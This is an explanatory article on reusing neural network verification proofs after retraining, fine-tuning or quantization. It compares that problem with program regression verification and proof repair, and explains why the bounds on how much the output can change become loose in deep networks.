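# Reusing verification results across retraining and fine-tuning of neural networks

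## What a neural network proof contains and what could be kept after an update

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving statements about how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a set. The set is usually infinite, so testing individual inputs can't cover all of it.

Such a proof is a calculation with the network's weights, the numbers inside it. Developers change the weights whenever they compress a network to make it run faster, correct its mistakes, or train it further on new data, and the old proof does not cover the new weights. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, observed that verifiers that aim for a definite answer then start from scratch, even after a slight change, and that developers therefore still judge a network mainly by its accuracy on test data.

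Verifying a network from scratch after an update takes a lot of computing time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes six image classifiers trained with methods designed to make them provably robust. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about these networks and left 2,994 unanswered. For one network, it failed to answer about one question in seven. How much of that work could be reused after an update depends on what a proof contains.

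### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W and adds constants b (the biases) to get z = Wx + b. It then applies ReLU, the rectified linear unit, to each entry of z to get h = ReLU(z), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each entry of h belongs to one neuron. If its z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Training sets both the weights and the biases; below, "weights" refers to both.

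A verifier proves that a network's output meets a given condition on every input in a given set. The set and the condition together are called a specification, or property. Specifications are narrow because, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, it would be unrealistic to try to prove that an image classifier is correct when nobody can write down a formula for recognising a cat. One long-studied group of specifications concerns ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. A typical one requires the advice to be a right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. The most studied property is local robustness, which requires all inputs within a stated distance of a given input to receive the same label. For a photograph, those inputs might be all the images obtained by shifting each pixel value by at most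 2/255 of its range.

### A small network and its proof tree

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), y = 1.5 − h1 − h2.

The property is y ≥ 0 for every x in [−1, 1]. It is true because h1 + h2 equals |x|, so y never falls below 0.5. A verifier has to prove this by a method that also works when the answer isn't obvious.

Verification usually starts with bound propagation, which passes the whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer inside a simple enclosing shape. The simplest shape is an interval for each neuron. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Multiplying by a negative constant multiplies both ends and swaps them, and ReLU applies to each end. Here x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 1], and y lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. The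 proved lower bound of −0.5 is too weak.

The interval bounds are loose because they treat h1 and h2 as unrelated. They allow both to equal 1 at once, though no x makes that happen. Albarghouthi shows the same defect in a network that adds x to −x, where the true output is always 0 but the intervals give [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1]. The problem arises at unstable neurons, whose inputs may be positive or negative within the region being checked. Both hidden neurons here are unstable. A neuron is stable when its input interval lies wholly on one side of zero, and its ReLU is then a straight line over that interval.

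A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves a property or returns a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. Interval propagation alone is sound but incomplete, and on the small network it can only return "unknown".

Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one by splitting an undecided problem into cases and bounding each case separately. The usual split is on the sign of one unstable neuron's input. Splitting on neuron 1 gives this record:

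| Node | Assumption | h1 | h2 | Proved about y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | y ≥ −0.5, undecided |
| First leaf | x ≥ 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | y ≥ 0.5 |
| Second leaf | x < 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | y ≥ 0.5 |

Every x falls under one of the two leaves, so the property holds. The record of splits is the proof tree (Ugare and colleagues call it a specification tree). This one has three nodes, and its leaves are the cases that were proved. The margin is how far the proved lower bound lies above the value at which the property would fail, here 0.5. Verifiers already compute this number. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls it the verifier assessment, and a positive value certifies the network. In the small network the bound is exact, reached at x = 1 and x = −1. In larger networks the proved margin usually understates the true one.

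Neuron 1's input is x itself, so this split also cuts the input range in half. In general, splitting on a neuron is different from splitting the input range. Splitting the input range works for networks with a handful of inputs but is impractical for images with thousands of pixels, where splitting on neurons is far more efficient, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022). Once a branch has fixed the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is linear there, and a bounding method that is exact on linear functions can decide whether the property holds in that branch. Plain intervals are not exact on linear functions, so complete verifiers use tighter shapes. Complete verification can require a very large tree, because splitting R neurons can produce 2^R leaves, and one ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. Verifiers keep the tree manageable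 by choosing splits well and proving most branches early.

The tree also depends on the bounding method. Albarghouthi describes zonotopes, shapes that store how each neuron depends on the inputs. For a ReLU whose input ranges over [−1, 1], the zonotope rule gives h1 = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25e, where e is an unknown error between −1 and 1, and by symmetry h2 = 0.25 − 0.5x + 0.25e′. The x terms cancel in the sum, so h1 + h2 is at most 1, which proves y ≥ 0.5 at the root without a split. All later numbers for the small network assume interval bounds, so that there is a tree to reuse.

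### What a finished run leaves behind

Every run produces at least a verdict: the property holds, the property fails, or the tool ran out of time. When the verdict is "holds", the run often produces nothing else. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that tools support "fails" with a counterexample but give no evidence for "holds". This matters because verifiers are large programs with bugs and rounding errors. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, although one unfinished prototype produced most of those answers. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs for "holds" as a longer-term goal.

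Running the network on a counterexample is enough to prove the violation. For example, if the output bias of the small network were 0.8 instead of 1.5, x = 1 would be a counterexample, with y = −0.2. After an update, running the new network on the same x shows whether the violation persists. If it doesn't, the new network could still violate the property on other inputs.

Bound propagation also yields a lower and an upper bound for each neuron at each node of the tree. The experiments in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) used networks of seven layers with 200 neurons each, which have 2,800 bounds per node. Most tools discard these bounds, but if kept, they can become a template, which is a set of values at a hidden layer from which the rest of the network is already proved to meet the specification. In the small network, the box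 with h1 in [0, 1] and h2 in [0, 0.5] is a template, since y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0 everywhere in it. A new question with x in [−0.2, 0.3] has hidden intervals [0, 0.3] and [0, 0.2], which lie inside the box, so the verifier can stop there. This containment of one shape in another is called subsumption, and whatever is proved of the larger shape also holds for the smaller.

The proof tree can also be kept, either on its own or with evidence at each leaf. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which every leaf carries a short list of multipliers. A separate checking program multiplies the network's equations by them and adds up the results to get a contradiction with the claim that a violation exists. In the first leaf above, the equation y = 1.5 − h1 − h2 and the bounds h1 ≤ 1 and h2 ≤ 0 together give y ≥ 0.5, which contradicts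 y < 0. The verifier derived the bound h2 ≤ 0 from x ≥ 0, and the proof has to store this lemma too.

These proofs grow very large. Isac and colleagues shrank them by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, by removing lemmas that no later step used. A proof can also be faulty even when the verdict is right. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof output to the open-source verifier Marabou. In its experiments, the checker could not confirm 77 leaves, although the final answers were correct.

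The last item is learned conflicts, which *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines as combinations of active and inactive neurons that no violating input can produce. The small network yields two conflicts, "neuron 1 active" and "neuron 1 inactive". Since every input produces one or the other, no violating input exists. A conflict stays valid for later queries on the same network with a narrower set of inputs or forbidden outputs, but it can fail when the weights change. For example, if h1 became ReLU(2x), the input x = 1 would activate neuron 1 and give the violating output y = −0.5.

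### Kinds of update

An update is any change of weights on a fixed architecture, that is, with the same layers and neurons connected in the same way. Ugare and colleagues list the common reasons for one, among them compression, repair of known mistakes and transfer to a new task. Ordered roughly by how much they change:

1. *Last layer only.* Developers freeze everything before the output layer and train that layer alone. Every hidden neuron computes what it did before.
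2. *Quantization.* Software rounds each weight to a coarser number format, for instance eight bits. Nearly all weights move, each by no more than the rounding step allows.
3. *Pruning.* Software sets some weights, often the smallest, to zero. Each of these changes by its full size, and the others stay put unless more training follows.
4. *Full fine-tuning.* Training continues on new data with all weights free to move. Nothing in the procedure limits how far they go.
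5. *Retraining from a new random start.* Old and new network share the architecture and perhaps the data. Neuron 17 in one has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the other.

The order is a rule of thumb. Rounding to two or three bits can do more damage than a short fine-tuning run, and the distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to how differently they behave. For example, swapping the two hidden neurons of the small network changes its incoming weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1 but leaves y the same for every x.

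The structure of a weight change can matter as much as its size. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning whose total change is small, fine-tuning that changes few weights, and low-rank fine-tuning, where the change to a large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, as in the popular method LoRA. Its protocols let a developer prove that a released model differs from a trusted one only in the permitted way. The proof concerns the weights and does not show whether the new model meets any specification.

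The standard benchmarks already include pairs of old and new networks. One benchmark in the 2026 competition supplies a pre-trained and a fine-tuned network for each of nine control tasks. The rules define an instance as one network, one specification and one time limit, so the two networks in a pair count as separate problems.

### Four meanings of reuse

Researchers use "reuse" and "incremental verification" for four different things. In the first, the old verdict carries over to the updated network. In the second, a proof made in advance covers a whole set of weights. Neither requires running the verifier after the update. The third rechecks old evidence, which takes some new calculation but no search. The fourth reuses search decisions from the old proof and is the only one that needs a new verification run.

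**The verdict holds without a new check.** Sometimes the update alone is enough to prove that the verdict cannot change. Doubling the weight into neuron 1 and halving the weight out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU(2x)/2 = ReLU(x). Raising the output bias from 1.5 to 1.6 raises y by 0.1 everywhere. A verdict can also carry over to a network that would be harder to verify from scratch. Relusplitter, a program used for one of the 2026 benchmarks, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons in order to make verification harder.

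**Rechecking old evidence takes little computation.** If the output weight on h1 changes from −1 to −1.2, the stored intervals for h1 and h2 remain correct in both leaves because nothing before them has changed. Only the final sum needs recomputing, which gives y ≥ 0.3 in the first leaf and still gives y ≥ 0.5 in the second. This check requires no search, but it can fail. With a weight of −1.6, the lower bound in the first leaf is −0.1, and x = 1 actually violates the property.

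**Old search decisions guide a new proof.** Suppose instead that the update changes a hidden weight, so that h1 = ReLU(1.2x). The verifier must discard the stored interval [0, 1] for h1, which is now wrong, but splitting on neuron 1 is still a good decision. The verifier can skip the failed attempt at the root and compute fresh bounds of 0.3 and 0.5 at the two leaves, which takes two bound computations instead of three. Reusing the split is sound because a neuron's input is either negative or it isn't, whatever the weights are. IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, builds on this observation.

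**A proof can cover a whole set of weights in advance.** Before any update, the developer can replace the output bias of 1.5 with an unknown b between 1 and 2. Both leaves then give y ≥ b − 1, which is never negative, so the property holds for every bias in that range. The range is a certified weight region, meaning a set of weights that are all proved to meet the specification. If a later update changes only the bias, to 1.1, the developer only has to check that 1.1 is between 1 and 2. The region gives no guarantee if the new bias is 0.95, or if the update also changes a hidden weight, even slightly.

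## How program verification reuses proofs after a code change

Outdated proofs were a problem in program verification long before anyone verified neural networks. Most edits to a program are meant to fix a bug, tidy the code or speed it up without affecting the rest of the program, but they often do affect it. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of fixes released for major operating systems were themselves incorrect. Verifying the whole program again after each edit would catch such mistakes, but it usually takes too much work.

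### Proving that two versions are equivalent

Regression verification proves that a new version of a program gives the same outputs as the old one. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, modelled it on regression testing, in which developers run both versions on a list of test inputs and compare the results. The proof covers every input. Nobody has to write a specification because the old version serves as one, but this means its bugs count as correct behaviour. If someone has already proved a property of the old program's outputs, a proof of equivalence extends that property to the new program.

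Equivalence between two functions usually means partial equivalence, which holds if they return the same output for the same input whenever both terminate. A new version that runs forever on some inputs can still be partially equivalent to the old one.

No algorithm can decide whether any two programs are equivalent. In *Regression verification*, Godlin and Strichman gave three reasons why proving equivalence can still be easier in practice than proving that a program meets an ordinary specification: it needs no written specification, it breaks naturally into smaller tasks, and loops are easier to handle. To verify a loop, a tool normally has to discover an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. When the tool compares two similar loops, it can usually use "both versions agree so far" as the invariant.

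RVT, a tool for C programs, pairs each old function with its new counterpart. It starts with functions that call no others and works up the call graph to their callers. Once RVT has proved a pair equivalent, it replaces all calls to either function with calls to the same placeholder, called an uninterpreted function. The verifier assumes only that this placeholder gives equal outputs for equal inputs.

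Suppose a program computes a delivery charge with three functions. `fee(w)` has forty lines and calls no other functions. `double(x)` returns `x + x`. `total(w)` returns `fee(w) + double(w)`. A programmer then changes only `double`, so that it returns `2 * x`.

| Pair | What the verifier compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `fee` | two identical texts | equivalent |
| `double` | `x + x` and `2 * x` | equal for every x |
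| `total` | `F(w) + D(w)` and `F(w) + D(w)` | equal, whatever F and D compute |

The verifier does not need to determine what the forty lines of `fee` do. According to *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification* (Veitsman, 2016), the work the method requires generally depends more on the size of the change than on the size of the programs.

Proving two recursive functions equivalent requires induction. RVT assumes that their recursive calls agree and proves that the two bodies then agree. Veitsman shows this with two versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of a and b. When the verifier replaces the recursive calls with a placeholder U, both versions return a if b is 0 and U(b, a mod b) otherwise, so they are equivalent. RVT first turns loops into recursive functions, so the same rule covers them.

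If the programmer had changed `double` to return `2 * x + 1`, the second check would have failed. The verifier could no longer have used a placeholder for `double`, and would have had to compare the two versions of `total` with the actual code of each version of `double` filled in. Strichman and Godlin point out that a change in one function also prevents the verifier from using a placeholder for any function that calls it, directly or indirectly, unless the tool can prove that the calling function still behaves the same.

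A bug fix is supposed to change behaviour, so requiring the old and new versions to be fully equivalent is often too strict. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function that trims a box by a fixed margin. The old version trims only the width, and the new one also trims the height. One caller reads only the width, so the fix doesn't affect it. Their tool describes the old function by a contract, which states what the function requires, what it guarantees and which memory it may change. Here the contract guarantees that the width shrinks by 2 but doesn't constrain the height.

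A language model proposes the contract, and a verifier checks that the old function always obeys it. The verifier then shows that every output the contract allows agrees with the new function's output on the width. The old function's real output is one of those outputs, so the two versions agree on the width. A bad guess by the language model wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, provided the verifier is sound. On EqBench-C, a collection of program pairs built by other researchers, the tool proved no false equivalence among the pairs it decided. It also found nine pairs that the collection wrongly labels as equivalent.

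Charalambous and colleagues also tested whether a contract that covers only what the caller needs is much weaker than one that covers more. They had three language models try to strengthen their contracts. The new contract was equivalent to the first in 18 of 20, 13 of 15 and 14 of 18 comparable cases for the three models. This test compares each contract only with the best one the same procedure could find, so a skilled person might still write a stronger one.

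### Keeping a verifier's intermediate results

A tool can also verify the new version against its specification in the ordinary way but start from results saved during the previous run. Many program verifiers work on a simplified model of the program that tracks only a few facts, such as whether a lock is open. If the model contains a path to an error, the verifier checks whether the real program could follow that path. If it couldn't, the verifier adds a fact that rules the path out and tries again. Each refinement takes a lot of computation. The final set of tracked facts is called the precision.

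Beyer, Löwe and colleagues (2013), in *Precision Reuse for Efficient Regression Verification*, saved the precision in a small text file and loaded it at the start of the next run. This is sound because the file only lists which facts to track, and the verifier works out from the new code whether each one holds. Loading the wrong file may make the run take longer, but the answer is still correct. Old splits in a neural network's proof tree are safe to reuse for much the same reason.

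Beyer and colleagues tested reuse on 1,119 revisions of 62 Linux device drivers, spread over more than five years. They combined these revisions with six rules for using the Linux kernel correctly, such as the rule that a driver must release every lock it takes, to get 4,193 verification tasks. They ran each task with two kinds of analysis, with and without reuse, for 16,772 runs in total. For the analysis that tracks logical statements about variables, reuse cut computing time by a factor of more than four on average. For one driver, the verifier usually needed 24 refinements and about 4.6 seconds per revision without reuse. With a complete precision from an earlier revision, it needed no refinements and about one second. Reuse did not prevent the verifier from solving any task that it could solve without reuse.

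The choice of tasks favoured the method. Beyer and colleagues picked drivers that took more than 20 seconds to verify and needed at least one refinement, and they left out revisions known to break a rule. But the edits were not small, averaging 688 changed lines between one revision and the next.

Somorjai's *Regression Verification with Precision Reuse* describes an attempt to reproduce the earlier results with a newer version of the same verifier and to replicate them in a different one. Reuse still helped in most cases, but the gains were smaller than before because refinement, the work that reuse saves, now takes a smaller share of the running time.

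Other tools store summaries, which describe what a procedure or loop does. *Efficient Summary Reuse for Software Regression Verification* reports that reusing summaries cut analysis time by 84% to 93% on 3,675 revisions of 488 Linux drivers. A summary is a claim about particular code, so if that code changes, the verifier has to check the summary again before relying on it, which isn't necessary for a precision.

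Answers to logical questions can remain reusable even longer. Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of input values and collects the conditions for taking each path. A constraint solver then decides whether any input meets all the conditions for a path, and this solving often takes most of the time. *Green* (Visser, Geldenhuys and Dwyer, 2012) proposed storing the solver's answers and reusing them.

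Suppose the solver has already found that some input satisfies both x + y < 0 and a > 10, and the next branch adds x − y = 2. The condition on a shares no variable with the new one, so the tool can drop it. The tool then rewrites the remaining constraints in a standard form, with x and y renamed v1 and v2, and looks up the result in the store. If a programmer renames variables or moves code, the tool produces the same standard form and finds the answer in the store. The answer depends only on the constraints, so it remains correct however the program changes, and it also holds for other programs.

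If the programmer changes a constant, the lookup fails. *Enhancing Reuse of Constraint Solutions to Improve Symbolic Execution* (2015) extended Green to find some of the answers that this lookup misses by using logical implication. For example, if no number satisfies both v > 5 and v < 3, then none satisfies both v > 6 and v < 3, because v > 6 is stricter than v > 5. Subsumption between shapes in a neural network proof uses the same reasoning.

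Abstract interpretation, the general theory behind bound propagation, computes approximate values such as intervals at each point of a program. *Demanded Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2021) describes how to keep these values up to date while a programmer edits the code. The analysis stores each value with a record of the values it was computed from. For example, in a four-line program where a is an input between 0 and 10, b = a + 1, c = 5 and d = b + c, the analysis stores [1, 11] for b and [6, 16] for d. If the programmer changes c to 7, the analysis discards the values for c and d and keeps those for a and b. It computes the new interval for d, [8, 18], only when someone asks for it.

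Loops complicate this, because the value at the start of a loop depends on the value at its end. The analysis adds a separate set of values for each pass through the loop until the intervals stop changing. The result matches that of a fresh analysis.

Facebook used an analyser called Infer to check code changes as developers submitted them. *Continuous Reasoning* (O'Hearn, 2018) argues that formal reasoning should keep pace with software development in this way. Infer computes a summary of each procedure, which describes the memory the procedure needs and what it leaves behind. The keynote slides *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* give the example of a procedure that takes two separate linked lists and leaves only the first. If its caller also has a third list, the summary still applies, and Infer can conclude that the procedure doesn't touch the third list. After an edit, Infer can therefore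 reuse the stored summaries of procedures that the edit doesn't affect.

The slides also report that in 2014, developers fixed about 0% of the problems Infer reported when it ran in bulk on code that had already been merged, and about 70% when the same analysis ran during code review. These figures measure how useful the reports were to developers, not how much computing time reuse saved. But they show why speed matters, since an analysis that takes too long will miss the review.

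### Repairing proofs in proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written by people. Rocq (formerly Coq), a widely used proof assistant, stores every proof as a term, an expression much like program code, and checks that the term proves the theorem. If someone changes a definition, the terms that mention it can fail this check even though the theorems are still true.

Numbers are a standard example. In the simplest definition, a number is either zero or the successor of another number, so 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero. A proof by induction has one case for zero and one for successors. This representation is slow, so a developer may want to switch to binary numbers. But binary numbers are built from digits, so the proof's two cases no longer fit the definition.

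*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) describes Pumpkin Pi, a tool that turns a proof about an old type into a proof about the type that replaces it. The tool needs an equivalence between the types, meaning a way to convert values in both directions without losing information, and a list of which parts of the old type match which parts of the new one. If the new type is binary numbers, for example, "successor" matches the function that adds one to a binary number. Induction matches the theorem that a statement holds for all binary numbers if it holds for zero and if, whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for that number plus one. Pumpkin Pi expresses the old proof in terms of the old parts and then replaces each with its counterpart.

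Some steps that were automatic now need a proof. With the old definition, Rocq can simplify (n + 1) + m to (n + m) + 1 just by running the definition of addition. Binary addition works digit by digit, so the same equation needs a lemma, which the repaired proof has to use explicitly. Rocq checks the repaired proof in full, like any other, so it rejects a faulty repair. This kind of reuse therefore mainly saves people the work of rewriting proofs, rather than computing time.

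The method has problems when one value has several representations. A queue, for example, can be stored as a single list or as two lists, one for each end. Many pairs of lists represent the same queue, so converting a pair to a single list and back may not return the original pair. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) extends Pumpkin Pi to such cases by treating different representations of the same value as equal. The developer still has to know how the old and new types correspond.

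### What an edit has to leave intact

All these methods save work by relying on some regularity in how people edit programs. The most obvious regularity is that edits are local. A change to one function usually leaves most others alone, so the tool can skip them or reuse earlier results about them. But some edits affect the whole program. During the period that Beyer and colleagues studied, Linux gained a feature for recording which branches a program takes, which added several lines of code to every if statement. A tool that skips only functions with unchanged text could have skipped little. Precision reuse works better for such edits, because the facts needed to prove that a driver handles its locks correctly can stay the same even when the surrounding code changes.

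Reuse also depends on the tool matching old parts of the program with new ones, usually by name. Beyer and colleagues considered attaching each fact to a numbered place in the program. If a programmer inserts one statement after place 6, the old places 7 to 10 become 8 to 11. Facts stored for places 5 to 10 then don't cover place 11, and the verifier has to rediscover them there. Attaching facts to whole functions avoids this, but renaming a function loses its facts. Attaching them to the whole program avoids both problems, but the verifier then tracks facts where they aren't needed.

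A name can also stay the same while its meaning changes. If a programmer switches a variable called `distance` from metres to feet, the stored fact that it never exceeds 100 may become false. A verifier that only tracks whether the fact holds will detect this, but one that assumes the fact is still true could produce a wrong proof.

Finally, a component needs a summary that hides its inside but keeps what its callers rely on. RVT's placeholders hide almost everything, which is sometimes too much. Suppose `total` used to call `double(w + 1)` and now computes `double(w) + 2`. Both give 2w + 2, but the verifier has only D(w + 1) and D(w) + 2 to compare and can't prove them equal. Too little detail about side effects causes similar trouble. If a contract doesn't list the memory a function may change, the verifier must assume that the function could have changed any memory it can reach, and Charalambous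 and colleagues note that this makes useful equivalence proofs impossible. Pointers are also a problem for Strichman and Godlin's method, because two versions may build identical data at different memory addresses, and the verifier then can't establish that their inputs are equal.

Two equivalent recursive functions can also make calls that don't match, which causes the proof to fail. Veitsman compares two functions that add up the numbers from 1 to n, one adding a single number per call and the other adding two. For n = 3, the verifier has to compare 3 + U(2) with 3 + 2 + U(1), where U stands for the recursive call, and it can't prove them equal. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, expand some of the calls until both functions make the same ones, and their tool can often find the right expansion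 automatically. But if one function adds up a list from the front and the other from the back, no expansion will make their calls match.

Programmers write a function so that its callers can ignore how it works. Nobody designs hidden neurons this way, and retraining usually changes all of them at once.

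## Why retraining a network cancels its earlier guarantees

Reusing program proofs relies on edits being local, names matching across versions, and functions hiding their inner workings from the code that calls them. Neural networks have much less of this structure. Further training changes weights in most layers, a neuron's position is a weak indicator of what it computes, and each layer passes its exact values to the next.

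### Training changes weights in every layer

Training software runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the target and computes the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each weight. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

Take the small network from the first section, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and suppose new data sets the target at x = 1 to 1 instead of 0.5. With half the squared error as the measure and a step size of 0.1, one training step gives

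y = 1.55 − 0.95 · ReLU(0.95x − 0.05) − ReLU(−x).

The step changed the output bias and neuron 1's input weight, bias and output weight. Only neuron 2's weights stayed the same, because neuron 2 is inactive at x = 1 and so doesn't affect the error there. Training on an example at x = −1 would change those too.

The property y ≥ 0 still holds on [−1, 1], and the margin has grown from 0.5 to 0.55, but the old proof doesn't show this.

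Ugare and colleagues identify such widespread changes as the main difference from program verification. They also note that networks are easier in one way, because an update doesn't change the control flow.

In the example, neuron 1 now gives a different output for every positive x, so an equivalence check like those in regression verification would fail at the first neuron. In a deeper network, every neuron that uses this output would usually change as well. A verifier therefore has to determine how large the difference can become at the network's output.

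### When the old verdict survives

The output change has a simple upper bound. In a network with L layers, let Wᵢ be the old weights of layer i and W′ᵢ the new ones. For an input x, let hᵢ be the output of layer i in the old network, with h₀ = x.

Suppose we replace the old network's weights with the new ones one layer at a time, starting with the last layer. Each replacement changes the output a little, and these changes add up to the full difference between the old and new networks' outputs. This is a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate output is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

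When the replacement reaches layer i, the layers before it still have their old weights, so its input is still hᵢ₋₁. Its weighted sum changes by (W′ᵢ − Wᵢ)hᵢ₋₁. ReLU can't enlarge a difference, since ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) are never further apart than a and b. Each later layer can multiply the difference by at most its norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any list of numbers. With ‖ ‖ for the norm of a layer or the length of a list, this gives

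output change ≤ sum over all layers i of ‖W′_L‖ × … × ‖W′ᵢ₊₁‖ × ‖W′ᵢ − Wᵢ‖ × ‖hᵢ₋₁‖.

For the last layer, the product of later norms is 1. If a layer's biases also change, the length of that change is added to ‖W′ᵢ − Wᵢ‖ × ‖hᵢ₋₁‖ before multiplying by the later norms. The old proof already contains bounds on hᵢ₋₁. If the total is no larger than the margin for every input in the specification, the verdict carries over without rerunning the verifier. In a classifier, the margin is the gap between two scores, and both can move, so twice the total must be no larger than the margin.

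*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) bounds how much a network's output can change when its weights change. The proof is by induction over the layers and assumes that no layer in a network of d layers changes by more than 1/d of its norm. The paper uses the bound to explain how well networks perform on new data, but the same derivation applies to weight changes from retraining. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives a similar bound for the gap between two class scores when only some chosen layers change.

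If the output weight on h1 in the original small network changes from −1 to −1.1, y shifts by at most 0.1, because h1 is at most 1. The margin is 0.5, so the property still holds, with y ≥ 0.4. If neuron 1's input weight also changes from 1 to 1.2, that adds at most 1.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.22. The total shift is then at most 0.32, which is still within the margin. The shift reaches 0.32 at x = 1, where y falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

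Changing the output weight to −1.6 makes the property false at x = 1 and gives a bound of 0.6, which exceeds the margin. But a bound above the margin doesn't always mean that the property fails. Changing the output weight to −0.4 also gives a bound of 0.6, but this only raises y, so the property remains true.

Ugare and colleagues prove a theorem for updates to the last layer alone. For a property about a single output, their limit on the change is the margin divided by the greatest possible Euclidean length of the list of values entering that layer. The size of a change to several weights is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the small network the limit is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, so the two output weights could become −1.3 and −1.4 together and the old tree would still prove the property. Ugare and colleagues left a similar theorem for their whole method to future work, partly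 because it would have to model how arbitrary weight changes affect the output.

### Why the bound is useless in deep networks

A change in an early layer is multiplied by the norms of all later layers. Suppose a network has twenty layers, each with a norm of 2, and an update changes the first by 0.001. For an input of length 1, the resulting bound on the change in output is 0.001 × 2¹⁹, or about 524. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) notes that layer norms are rarely below 1, so such products grow exponentially with depth.

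Some of this growth is real. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) begins its analysis with a network that only multiplies its input by two numbers, f(x) = a · b · x. If there were a hundred numbers instead, raising each by 1% would make the output 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as large. For deep networks without ReLUs, *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) likewise finds bounds that are roughly exponential in the change per layer.

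Much of the growth is slack, however, because a norm describes the worst case for one layer, and the worst cases of different layers seldom coincide. The output layer of the small network has weights −1 and −1, so its norm is √2, about 1.41. A difference grows by that factor only if both hidden neurons shift equally in the same direction. Changing neuron 1's input weight moves only h1, so the true factor is 1. The same slack in each of twenty layers would make the bound about a thousand times too large.

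In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, while capping the norms of their weight matrices. The largest had 145 million weights. They combined the components' bounds into a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. This limit also matters for weight updates, because changing an early layer changes the input to all later layers.

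For the transformer that matched the ordinary model's accuracy of 39.4% on internet text, the bound was 10²⁶⁴, but the largest value inside that network on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. With a bound that large, no realistic margin is enough to cover even a tiny update.

Training can lower the bound, but it can also reduce accuracy. A transformer with a bound below 10 reached only 21.2% accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues had better results with a small image classifier, which had a bound of 15.2 at 45% accuracy. An ordinarily trained network with the same accuracy had a bound of 7,618.8.

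Intervals have the same problem as norms. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) give each weight a range and propagate the ranges through the network. They report that the resulting bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and that ranges on early layers loosen them disproportionately. An update to the last layer avoids most of this looseness because no later layer can amplify the change.

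### Neurons can trade places

Swapping neurons within a layer, together with their weights, leaves a network's function unchanged, but stored proofs depend on the order.

Add a third neuron, ReLU(x + 2), to the original small network and give it an output weight of 0, so that it contributes nothing. Then swap it with neuron 1, along with its weights and bias. For x in [−1, 1], the neurons and their output ranges are:

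| Position | Old neuron | Stored range | New neuron | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(x) | [0, 1] | ReLU(x + 2) | [1, 3] |
| 2 | ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] | ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] |
| 3 | ReLU(x + 2) | [1, 3] | ReLU(x) | [0, 1] |

The swap doesn't change the function, so the property still holds. But the stored range for neuron 1 is now wrong. If later training gave this neuron an output weight of −0.4, the neuron could lower y by as much as 1.2, while the stored range would give a maximum of only 0.4. A tool that used the stored range could then accept an invalid proof.

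The old split on neuron 1 is still sound but no longer useful. In the new network, neuron 1 is active for every x in [−1, 1], so the "inactive" branch is empty and the "active" branch is the original problem, with the same inconclusive bound of y ≥ −0.5. The verifier has to split again, on neuron 2 or 3, which brings the total to four bound computations, one more than starting from scratch.

The output-change bound does no better because it compares weights position by position. It allows y to change by about 8.5, although y doesn't change at all.

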